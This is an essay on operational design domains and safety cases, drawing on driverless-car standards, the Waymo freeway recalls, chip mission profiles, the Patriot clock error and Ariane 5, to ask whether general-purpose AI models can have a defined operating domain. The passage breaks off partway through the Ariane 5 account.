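# The missing operational design domain for general-purpose AI

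## What an operating domain does in a safety argument

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which engineers design an automated system to work. The term comes from driverless cars, where the conditions include road type, speed, weather and time of day. A manufacturer argues only that its car is safe inside this domain. It tests the car there and builds in a way for it to stop when conditions fall outside the domain. People use general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to draft letters, repair software and ask about chest pains, but no developer has set down the conditions under which it expects its model to work safely.

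### The safety case

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries use a document called a safety case to argue that a system is safe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". The developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to license a plant or release a product. A reviewer then looks for flaws in it, and it goes to whoever makes the decision, often a board or a regulator. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the reviewer and the decision-maker assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

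Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate that a system was safe by showing that it followed specific design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, people began to doubt that following rules made developers examine the safety of the whole system. A plant can still explode even if all its pipes have the approved thickness. Safety cases grew out of this doubt, so they have to address the outcome. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They note that some critics think safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though practitioners mostly rate it well.

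Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), quote the standard wording that a safety case justifies that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The claim has to specify both the application and the environment. A climbing rope that is safe for a climber may be a bad choice for towing a car, and the same rope holds less well when soaked. An engineer who calls the rope "safe" without stating its use and conditions has not made a claim that anyone could test.

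### The operational design domain

For an automated system, the ODD specifies the environment part of that claim. The usual definition, from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, is the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One J3016 example is a vehicle that drives only within a particular military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. The standards body ISO has adopted the same idea in *Road Vehicles*, its specification for writing such domains, and the United Nations has done so in its driving rules.

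A feature has one domain, however many conditions that domain contains, and it works as designed only while all of them hold. A vehicle driving on the base at noon at 30 miles per hour is outside its domain because it is going too fast. Engineers call the moment when real conditions leave the domain an ODD exit. Identifying an exit takes judgement as well as measurement, because conditions can lapse briefly. SAE International describes a motorway system that needs clear lane markings and reaches a short stretch where they have faded. The system can follow the car ahead or a digital map for a while, and this need not count as an exit. If the markings stay faint for longer, the system asks the human to take over.

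A mission profile, which engineers also write in advance, is a quantified statement of the loads, durations and conditions that a system must withstand in its intended use. For an engine controller, it might give the number of cold starts and the hours at each temperature over fifteen years. Engineers use it to make the part strong enough. An ODD instead marks the conditions beyond which the manufacturer no longer promises that the automation will work. Intended purpose is a legal term. In EU law, it is the use for which a provider says a system is meant, and it determines the provider's duties. A provider can declare that its software is for sorting job applications, but the software need not react when a customer uses it to sort tenants.

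### Five functions of a domain

Engineers use an operating domain for five things, and its substitutes are easiest to judge against the same five. In *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins advises car makers on all of them. The household examples below are only illustrations.

1. The developer states the conditions in advance. A ladder carries a label with its maximum load, which the buyer can read before climbing it. For a car, Hawkins ties each limit to a cause: cameras may work poorly in bright, low sunlight, and water or ice changes the stopping distance. If an important condition is missing from the description, engineers may never consider it at all.

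2. The conditions bound the test plan. A watchmaker that sells a watch as good to 100 metres tests it at that pressure, with some margin, and has no reason to try 3,000. Car makers use the domain to choose test environments and simulations, and to judge whether their data cover enough of what the car will meet.

3. Someone, or some instrument, can check the conditions in operation. A lift measures its load and will not move when there are too many people in it. Ryan and McDermid mention equipment built for a certain temperature range, where a simple sensor is enough to reveal a breach.

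4. Leaving the conditions triggers a fallback. An electric kettle needs water in it, and if it boils dry a cut-out switches off the element. A car may hand control back to a driver. A more automated one gets itself into what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, turning on its hazard lamps and summoning help.

5. The developer can reduce the domain when a hazard appears. If inspectors find cracks in a bridge, the road authority lowers the weight limit, and lorries go round while cars keep crossing. Hawkins gives the same advice for a vehicle whose safety the developer cannot demonstrate in the conditions as first defined: add restrictions.

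Many ordinary products work acceptably with only part of this. A ladder can't weigh its climber, but that is tolerable because the climber knows roughly what he weighs, understands the label, and can get down. Ryan and McDermid argue that traditional engineering could rely on operators who understood the environment much as the designers did and would notice when the system had left it, but that this no longer holds with machine learning. They give the example of an image-recognition program that mistook street art on the side of a building for a bus. Someone writing a domain for that program would have listed fog and rain, since those are hard for people, but would probably not have thought of murals.

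Ryan and McDermid raise a real objection to relying too heavily on domains. They think a domain written in human terms can create false confidence, and they would rather see engineers probe the trained model to find out where it actually works, though they are unsure how feasible this is. The written domain is still needed, and in their own proposal it remains the starting point for designing the system, but its conditions can be clearly stated and easily checked and still be the wrong ones.

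### General-purpose models and how they reach people

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do a wide range of tasks and was not built for one stated purpose. Developers train it on very large and varied collections of text, images or other data, and the same model can then summarise a report, translate it, or write a program to check its figures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

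The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a product or service, and the user uses the result. One company can fill two of these roles. How much each party knows about the model's use depends on how the model reaches the user.

With a chat app, the model's developer is normally also the deployer. It can read the conversations, but it knows little about who is typing or what that person will do with the answer. A developer can also sell access through a programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model and get replies. A programmer might use an API to sort ten thousand contracts overnight and never tell the developer why. Many deployers build a product under their own name on another company's model, such as a customer-service chatbot. They usually steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives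 before any user writes to it. An airline might instruct its chatbot to discuss only bookings. The deployer then understands the task far better than the developer does. Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall weights once they are out, and that people can more easily remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it.

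### Why nobody wrote a domain

To write an ODD, a developer has to know what the system will be doing, for whom, and in what surroundings. The developer of a general-purpose model knows none of these when it releases the model, and for some forms of access it never learns them. For example, a question about how much of a common painkiller is safe for a 14-kilogram child may come from a nurse, a frightened parent or a novelist, or through a pharmacy's app where a pharmacist reads every answer before it goes out. The harm a wrong answer could do differs between these cases, even when the question is worded identically. A car's sensors can detect rain, but a model has only what people and software send it.

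Bengio and colleagues write that the range of possible uses makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every way a model could fail. Because one model serves many sectors, neither developers nor regulators can easily track all its applications. Test scores also do not transfer reliably from one setting to another. They cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. In another study, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores hardly changed. A deployer might well make that adjustment after the developer has finished testing.

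A developer who declared a general-purpose model's domain unlimited would lack the kind of standard that exists for cars with no ODD limit. Those cars are Level 5, the top of SAE International's scale. They still only drive on roads, and they must cope anywhere that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably drive an ordinary vehicle. Their task stays the same, and most people can recognize bad driving. A general-purpose model's task changes, since it may draft a will for one user and debug a payroll system for the next.

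Buhl and colleagues try to write a safety case anyway. They take "operational context" broadly, to mean roughly the setting of use, and expect that for the most capable models it will often be wide release to many people who use the system in open-ended ways. Their sketch for such a release describes the model's size and training, API access for anyone with a free account, and an AI assistant that will flag suspected breaches of the usage policy to staff, but it doesn't mention tasks or surroundings. The case expires once the model has improved beyond a stated buffer, and the developer must then prepare a new one.

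The sketch can do without an operating domain because it makes an inability argument, in which the developer shows that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. A model that cannot help anyone make a weapon cannot do so in a hospital or a barracks, so the argument does not depend on where the model is used. But the argument covers very little. The sketch sets its limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more, so it does not cover harms such as a wrong dose given to one child.

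The argument is weakening even for catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards work, which depends on the conditions of use. Some safeguards fail, for instance, when the user writes in a language that was rare in the training data. The developer therefore has to account for these conditions without an operating domain that specifies them.

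Developers can come closer to defining an operating domain when they control the environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different safeguards for each stage: sandboxes for models still in research, close monitoring for models used inside the company, and protection against misuse and misalignment "at scale" for models released outside it. A sandbox is close to an operating domain because the company decides what is in it and can see when something gets out. After release, the company can't draw such a boundary. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. It attributed the difficulty to the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. That is surely part of the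 reason, but even a perfectly understood model would be released to unknown people for unknown tasks.

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has proposed a way to start writing operating domains for AI. Companies and lawmakers have meanwhile used substitutes, including lists of forbidden uses, legal classes of use, products limited to one job, and access restricted to vetted customers. EU chemicals law also has to cover substances that go into almost anything, and it handles their uses one at a time. Can any of these approaches perform all five functions of a domain, or enough of them to support the claim that a general-purpose model is safe?

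## Driverless cars: a domain that can be written down, monitored and reduced

Car makers have had an international format for describing operating domains since 2023, when ISO published standard 34503, *Road Vehicles*. The format is mainly for cars at Levels 3 and 4 of SAE International's scale. A Level 3 car drives itself but needs a person ready to take over, while a Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without one. The shared format lets buyers and manufacturers describe the same roads in the same terms. A city council could use it to specify the robotaxi service it wants to buy, and a manufacturer could set out what its car can and can't do, then build the safety case on that description.

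### Writing the domain down

ISO sorts the conditions into three groups. Scenery is everything that doesn't move: the type of road, its lanes, edges and surface, the junctions, and the signs. It includes traffic lights, which change colour but stay in place, and roadworks, which are temporary structures. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, light, and particles in the air such as smoke. ISO adds connectivity to this group because a car may depend on a data link. Dynamic elements are the things that move, including other road users and the car itself.

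A manufacturer then writes statements about these conditions, and the format in *Road Vehicles* allows three kinds. Inclusions name what the car can handle, exclusions name what it has to avoid, and conditional statements tie one limit to another, such as a lower top speed in rain. The boundaries also have to be objective. Anyone with a gauge can check a limit of 10 millimetres of rain an hour, whereas drivers in Bergen and Phoenix would disagree about what counts as heavy rain.

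Here is a short domain for an imaginary robotaxi. The numbers are only illustrations, and a real manufacturer would have to justify each one.

| | Included | Excluded | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | A mapped area of 240 km²; streets with limits up to 70 km/h; freeways; lanes at least 2.8 m wide | Unpaved roads; gradients above 12%; lanes closed for roadworks | Tunnels over 500 m long, only if the data link works throughout |
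| Environmental conditions | Day and night; −5 to 42 °C | Snow or ice on the road; rain above 10 mm/h; visibility below 150 m | In rain of 2 to 10 mm/h, no faster than 90 km/h |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians; own speed up to 105 km/h | Crowds in the roadway | Within 30 m of a pedestrian in the roadway, no faster than 30 km/h |

The entries look alike, but the car has to check them in very different ways. It can look up the type of road on its map before it sets off, and a sensor on the windscreen can measure the rain. To stay out of a closed lane, it has to recognise cones and barriers that weren't there yesterday, possibly at 100 km/h. ISO's standard doesn't cover the monitoring of conditions, so a manufacturer can follow the format exactly and still list a condition that its car can't reliably detect.

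### Design, target and current domain

The ODD is a specification of the car. ISO uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions the car will meet where it operates. A third term, current operational domain, covers the conditions immediately around the car at a given moment.

Suppose the imaginary robotaxi works in a city that gets a few cloudbursts of 20 mm/h every summer. The cloudbursts are part of the target domain but lie outside the ODD, so the operator has to plan for them, perhaps by watching the forecast and keeping the cars off the road. If a cloudburst starts while a car is on the freeway, the current domain leaves the ODD when the rain passes 10 mm/h, and the fallback has to start. This fallback, which ISO calls a minimal risk manoeuvre, might mean slowing down, taking the next exit and parking.

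The car has to carry out that manoeuvre in rain beyond its written limit. The manufacturer therefore needs to set that limit some way below what the car can actually handle, so that the car has time to get off the road before the rain becomes too heavy for it to drive in.

ISO is a little inconsistent about how the ODD and the target domain should compare. It expects the target domain to be larger than the ODD, but a few lines later it expects the ODD of any car working there to cover the whole target domain. Presumably full coverage is the goal but ODDs usually fall short of it. When they do, the manufacturer has to add measures to reduce the risk. ISO also concedes that in practice no ODD will cover everything that can occur in a target domain, so it insists on a fallback.

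### From the domain to tests

An ODD lists conditions but no events, so engineers have to add events to turn it into a test. They choose a behaviour for the car from a library and specify what the other road users do and what triggers those actions. They write out the resulting scenario in increasing detail.

A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a slower car cutting in ahead of the robotaxi from the next lane on a freeway. ISO also has an abstract level, which states such a description more formally. A logical scenario turns the description into parameters with ranges. For the cut-in, these could be the robotaxi's speed (60 to 130 km/h), the gap between the cars at the moment of the cut-in (5 to 50 metres) and the difference in speed (0 to 40 km/h). A concrete scenario fixes one value for each, such as 100 km/h, 20 metres and 30 km/h. Only a concrete scenario can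 be run in a simulator or on a test track.

If engineers move through each range in steps of 5, they get 15 speeds, 10 gaps and 9 speed differences. A one-sentence description of one manoeuvre therefore produces 15 × 10 × 9 = 1,350 concrete tests.

The ODD then determines what each test is for. The imaginary robotaxi may drive at up to 105 km/h, so ten of the 15 speeds, and 900 of the tests, lie inside its domain. The other 450 tests are at speeds outside it. ISO also wants engineers to test outside the ODD, to make sure that nobody can use the system there. One test may be enough for that here, since the engineers only need to find out whether the car refuses to go faster than 105 km/h. The conditional statement about rain adds a wet version of the grid, which stops at 90 km/h and so has seven speeds and 630 tests.

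Engineers also need to decide what counts as passing, and some of these tests no car could pass by braking. Suppose the robotaxi takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, while the car in front holds its speed. To avoid a collision, the robotaxi needs a gap of at least

*vt + v²/2a*

where *v* is the speed difference in metres per second, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking. With a speed difference of 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, the gap has to be 5.6 + 7.7 = 13.3 metres. A cut-in at 5 or 10 metres ends in a collision unless the robotaxi can swerve, and one at 15 metres need not. Over the whole grid, six of the 90 pairings of gap and speed difference are unavoidable in this sense. With 15 speeds each, they account for 90 of the 1,350 tests. If a wet road reduces the braking to 5 metres per second squared,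 the count is nine pairings and 135 tests. The engineers need another rule for these, for example that the robotaxi must do at least as well as a careful human driver would.

The robotaxi's own speed doesn't appear in the formula, but it still belongs in the grid. Tyres and sensors behave differently at 130 km/h, and the robotaxi's speed matters a great deal if the car in front brakes to a standstill instead of holding its speed.

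The grid would miss a fault that shows up only at a gap of 12 metres, so engineers would want finer steps wherever the results start to get worse. Adding five levels of rain and four of light would turn the 1,350 tests into 27,000 for the cut-in alone. ISO therefore asks engineers to compare their tests with the ODD to see which parts they have covered. For the imaginary robotaxi, the comparison would show that no tests include pedestrians, tunnels or closed lanes. Engineers can track coverage this way because gaps, speeds and rainfall are quantities, unlike the sentences people type to a language model.

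### Rules that rely on the domain

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. There are two because the forum works under two treaties. Countries in the older treaty, including Japan and most of Europe, recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Countries in the newer one, including the United States and China, write the common requirements into their own law. Under the UN rules, a manufacturer must describe the operational design domain of each automated feature and present a safety case for the car in that domain. The system must recognise whether the domain's conditions hold, refuse to start when they don't, and fall back when they lapse. The authorities examine the safety case together with the company's safety management and carry out tests on tracks and public roads.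 After launch, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its cars and reporting what it finds.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ties the domain to the permits it issues for driverless cars. On 28 April 2026 it announced stricter rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer has to test first with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles in each phase for an ordinary car, and it has to prepare a structured safety case. The regulations call for the 50,000 miles with a driver to be driven on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". According to Inside Global Tech, a manufacturer that later widens the domain through any of seven specified changes, even a change in the days of operation, needs a modified permit and has to meet further mileage and safety-case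 requirements.

The new rules also let officials shrink a domain. When public safety requires it, the California DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or the weather its cars may drive in, instead of having to either leave the whole permit in place or take it away. Local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter, for example around a fire. A company that receives the order has two minutes to direct its cars out of the area.

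### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was the first company in the United States to offer driverless rides on freeways. The rides began on 12 November 2025 for some riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Miami and Austin followed. Waymo's domain was growing in other ways too. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission approved the company's passenger safety plan for an "expanded operational design domain" with a larger area and a new vehicle, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

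Waymo reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that its cars had driven into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo found that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

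In June Waymo issued a recall, which for a company that owns its whole fleet can mean a software update and some paperwork. The recall covered only the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo's first filing with NHTSA, on 17 June, described the remedy in general terms. The company began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 2 July it reported that all the recalled cars had new software, which improved their recognition of construction zones and slowed them down when they might be in one.

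Closed-lane incidents continued after the remedy. Waymo recorded eight more between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which draws on the later recall documents. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three more Waymo cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

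On Interstate 280, another car tried to get past a traffic break, in which police cars deliberately slow all the lanes behind them. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving from 11 November, one day less than a year after the first freeway rides. A DMV spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. He said earlier restrictions and corrective actions had followed the incidents of 18 May. The order applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

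The dates are unclear. The DMV's spokesman pointed to three cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that he dated this to 5 November. The recall documents describe three cars entering closed lanes on 9 November. KQED, writing on 17 November, put the Route 101 incident in the previous week, which fits the later date better. These could be two separate incidents or one with a wrong date. If there was only one, and it happened on 9 November, the DMV acted just after Waymo's latest fix had failed.

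The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo stopped its freeway rides everywhere, although the DMV has no authority outside California. The pause affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Rides on ordinary streets continued in all of Waymo's metropolitan areas, of which Potter counts 15 and Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13. Both report that freeway rides had been available in only five. Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

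On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. The one for closed freeway lanes covers 4,488 vehicles, more than in June, and includes the sixth generation of its driving system as well as the fifth. Waymo has not finished a remedy, and for now it is keeping the cars off freeways, as Rivers explains. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

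The DMV removed freeways from the domain and left the rest of the service running. It could do so because "freeway" was already a category in the permit, on the map and in the software. The ban is much broader than the fault, since it covers every freeway at every hour and the fault concerned only closed lanes. A ban on closed lanes alone would have been useless, because the cars could not reliably tell when they were in one. A regulator has to restrict the domain using conditions that the car or its operator can detect. Freeways are easy to find on a map, but cones that a crew put out the night before may not be on it.

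Removing freeways from the domain worked every time, because a car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a closed lane on one. Waymo's other fixes worked less well. It changed its operations after April and its software in June and again on 6 November, and after each change more cars drove into closed lanes. Of a domain's five functions, checking the conditions and triggering a fallback failed here, while reducing the domain worked. The reduction was also quick because Waymo owns every car, so it didn't have to notify owners who might ignore the notice.

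Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That may well be true, but it doesn't count against the DMV's order. Cars can have a low crash rate over all miles and still be dangerous on one kind of road, and most of the people at risk in a construction zone are not Waymo's passengers. Because the domain of Waymo's service is divided into parts, the DMV could judge one part separately.

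An operator can easily reduce the domain when a hazard is confined to conditions it can do without, but some hazards aren't. Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand at intersections. A car had followed an officer's directions, something then blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. A robotaxi company can't drop intersections from its domain and stay in business, so Waymo changed the software. NHTSA is also looking into robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, most of them after Waymo had sent out an update to prevent it, as Claims Journal reported. Waymo could keep every robotaxi off the streets when school buses run, but it would lose its busiest hours.

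### What a written domain misses

In *Road Vehicles*, ISO treats the ODD of a Level 5 car as unlimited, so there are no limits to tighten. No set of conditions bounds the test plan, and the car can't trigger a fallback by leaving its domain. A regulator could still ban the car from freeways, but its domain would then be limited, making it a Level 4 car. In practice, a single serious hazard can disprove the claim that a car's domain is unlimited.

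For cars below Level 5, the Waymo recalls provide a test of Ryan and McDermid's objection that a domain written in human terms can differ from the one in which a trained program really works. Waymo's cars had permission to drive on freeways, and evidently could for most of each trip. But the domain in which they really worked excluded places where crews had closed a lane, and Waymo learned this from its cars' mistakes on public roads.

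The Waymo case only partly supports the objection. Roadworks have their own heading in ISO's format, so an engineer working through that list would be unlikely to overlook them. The problem was in how the car recognised a condition that people had already thought of. The street art in Ryan and McDermid's example is a harder case, because a test grid built from the list would not include it, however fine the grid's steps.

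The cut-in example illustrates their remedy, which is to probe the trained program. Engineers would use the results of the 1,350 tests to find the limits of the car's competence, rather than treat the tests as a checklist. If the car did well at every gap above 15 metres but became erratic at 12, either the written domain or the software would have to change. This is feasible with three parameters, but a camera image has millions of pixels, and the ways two images can differ have no predefined labels or ranges.

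Even a good map of where the program is competent would have to give an operator something to act on. If probing had shown that Waymo's software was weak wherever cones stood at an odd angle, the company would still have had to teach the car to notice such cones or keep it off roads where they might be. It would probably have had to stop driving on freeways, as it did in November.

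## Engineered systems used outside their intended mission: Patriot and Ariane 5

Waymo's cars failed on roads that their written domain included, but other systems have failed after people gave them a job that their designers hadn't planned for. This happened to a Patriot missile battery in the 1991 Gulf War and to the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996. In both cases, people exceeded a numerical limit. Makers of car electronics routinely use such limits, and their method shows what a written mission makes possible.

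### A chip's mission in hours and degrees

The main item in the mission profile of a car's chips is heat, which slowly ages silicon. Manufacturers cannot wait fifteen years to find out whether a chip lasts that long, so engineers run the chips at a higher temperature for a shorter time and calculate how much ordinary use this represents.

The industry standard is the Automotive Electronics Council's *AEC-Q100* (2014), which gained a worked example in its 2014 revision. The chip maker Monolithic Power Systems (MPS) reprints the example in *Automotive Electronics Reliability Testing Starts and Ends with the Mission Profile*. The chip has to work for 12,000 hours over fifteen years, a little over two hours a day, at an average junction temperature of 87 °C. The junction temperature is that of the silicon itself, which runs hotter than the air around it. The test takes place at 125 °C. The Arrhenius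 equation gives the acceleration factor *A*, the number of hours of use that one test hour represents:

*A = exp[(Eₐ/k)(1/Tᵤ − 1/Tₜ)]*

*Tᵤ* and *Tₜ* are the temperatures in use and in the test, measured in kelvin, so 87 °C becomes 360 and 125 °C becomes 398. *Eₐ* is the activation energy, which measures how strongly heat speeds up a particular kind of failure. The example uses 0.7 electronvolts, a typical value. *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin, which relates temperature to energy. The function exp raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.

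*Eₐ/k* is about 8,123 and the difference between the two fractions is about 0.000265. Their product is 2.15, which makes *A* about 8.6. Dividing 12,000 by 8.6 gives roughly 1,390 test hours, and the table in the standard lists 1,393. The *Handbook for Robustness Validation of Semiconductor Devices in Automotive Applications* (2015), from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, does the same calculation for a shorter mission and converts 2,000 hours at 87 °C into 232 test hours. Multiplying by six to cover 12,000 hours gives 1,392.

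The standard test lasts only 1,000 hours, though, which represents 8,615 hours of use. In the standard's example, a chip that passes has therefore been tested for the equivalent of about 72 percent of its mission. An engineer can see the gap because both the mission and the test are measured in hours, and can close it by testing for longer.

The result also depends heavily on *Eₐ*. The same mission needs about 3,300 test hours with a value of 0.42, which ZVEI uses for one kind of transistor ageing, but about 550 with 1.0, which it uses for copper spreading through the chip. An engineer who assumes the wrong kind of failure can therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still get a bad forecast.

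The profile is most useful when a company wants to put an existing chip into a different product. MPS works through a second profile, with 45,000 operating hours at −40 to 125 °C and the rest of the fifteen years parked. This profile requires about 5,900 test hours, almost six times as many as the standard test. The company that builds the control unit can make this comparison before it buys anything, then decide whether to cool the chip better, ask for a longer or hotter test, or choose another chip.

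Driverless vehicles may change the mission much more. According to Semiconductor Digest, chips in ordinary cars are powered on for 8,000 to 12,000 hours, against 100,000 or more in commercial self-driving electric vehicles. At 87 °C, simulating 100,000 hours of use would take 11,600 test hours, or about sixteen months. Semiconductor Digest warns that stretching the simple heat test this far can give false assurance, and recommends studying each way the chip wears out. The calculation does at least show that the old test evidence doesn't cover the new use.

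### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery protecting the air base there did not fire. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, explained why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles over Europe, at speeds up to about Mach 2. To avoid detection, a battery was meant to move around and operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the Army put its batteries in permanent positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5.

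When a Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next, and the system processes only signals from that patch of sky, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the system confirms that it is a Scud and can engage it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, starting from zero at switch-on. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1. Binary has no exact form for 0.1, just as decimals have none for one third, so the computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short. The computer scientist Robert Skeel calculated the effect in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992). The stored value was too small by a fraction of 2⁻²⁰, about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the clock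 was therefore slow by 360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ = 0.34 seconds.

Tracking a missile requires the time between two radar pulses, so the timing error would have cancelled out if both readings had been slow by almost the same amount. Skeel found that when programmers adapted the software to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion in only some of the half-dozen places that needed it. The software therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the whole error stayed in the result.

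GAO calculated how the error grew:

| Hours since start | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the range gate had shifted far enough to miss the target, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. The figure of 687 metres for the shift at Dhahran assumes a Scud moving at 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 metres, still four times the shift needed to lose the target.

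On 11 February, two weeks before the failure, the Army received recordings from Israeli batteries showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared these might shut the system down. The Patriot loses a target at a shift of 50 percent, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so a battery could run for 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours before it lost targets. GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to calculate this limit. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more.

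They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. The battery at Dhahran must have been running since at least that day. The corrected software reached it on 26 February, after delays in arranging transport.

Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. An order on 21 February to restart every eight hours would have limited the shift to 55 metres. It would have narrowed the Patriot's domain and, like the ban on Waymo's freeway driving, would have worked before anyone had finished the repair. The condition was also easy to check. Waymo's cars had trouble recognising a closed lane, but the Patriot's computer already counted the time since its last start. A warning light would have needed little more than a comparison of that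 count with the eight-hour limit.

The soldiers might have died even if the battery's clock had been correct. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so the battery might have fired and missed.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The independent Ariane 5 Inquiry Board published its findings six weeks later in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

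Ariane 5 measured its movements with an inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The unit, and especially its software, was almost the same as on Ariane 4. Each rocket carried two units, one active and one as a backup.

Part of the software aligned the unit before launch, and its results meant nothing after liftoff. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, after a halt in the last few seconds before launch, the crew could restart the countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

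During those 40 seconds the alignment software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which cannot be larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4's path the value stayed well below this limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 37 seconds after the ignition command the value became too large to convert.

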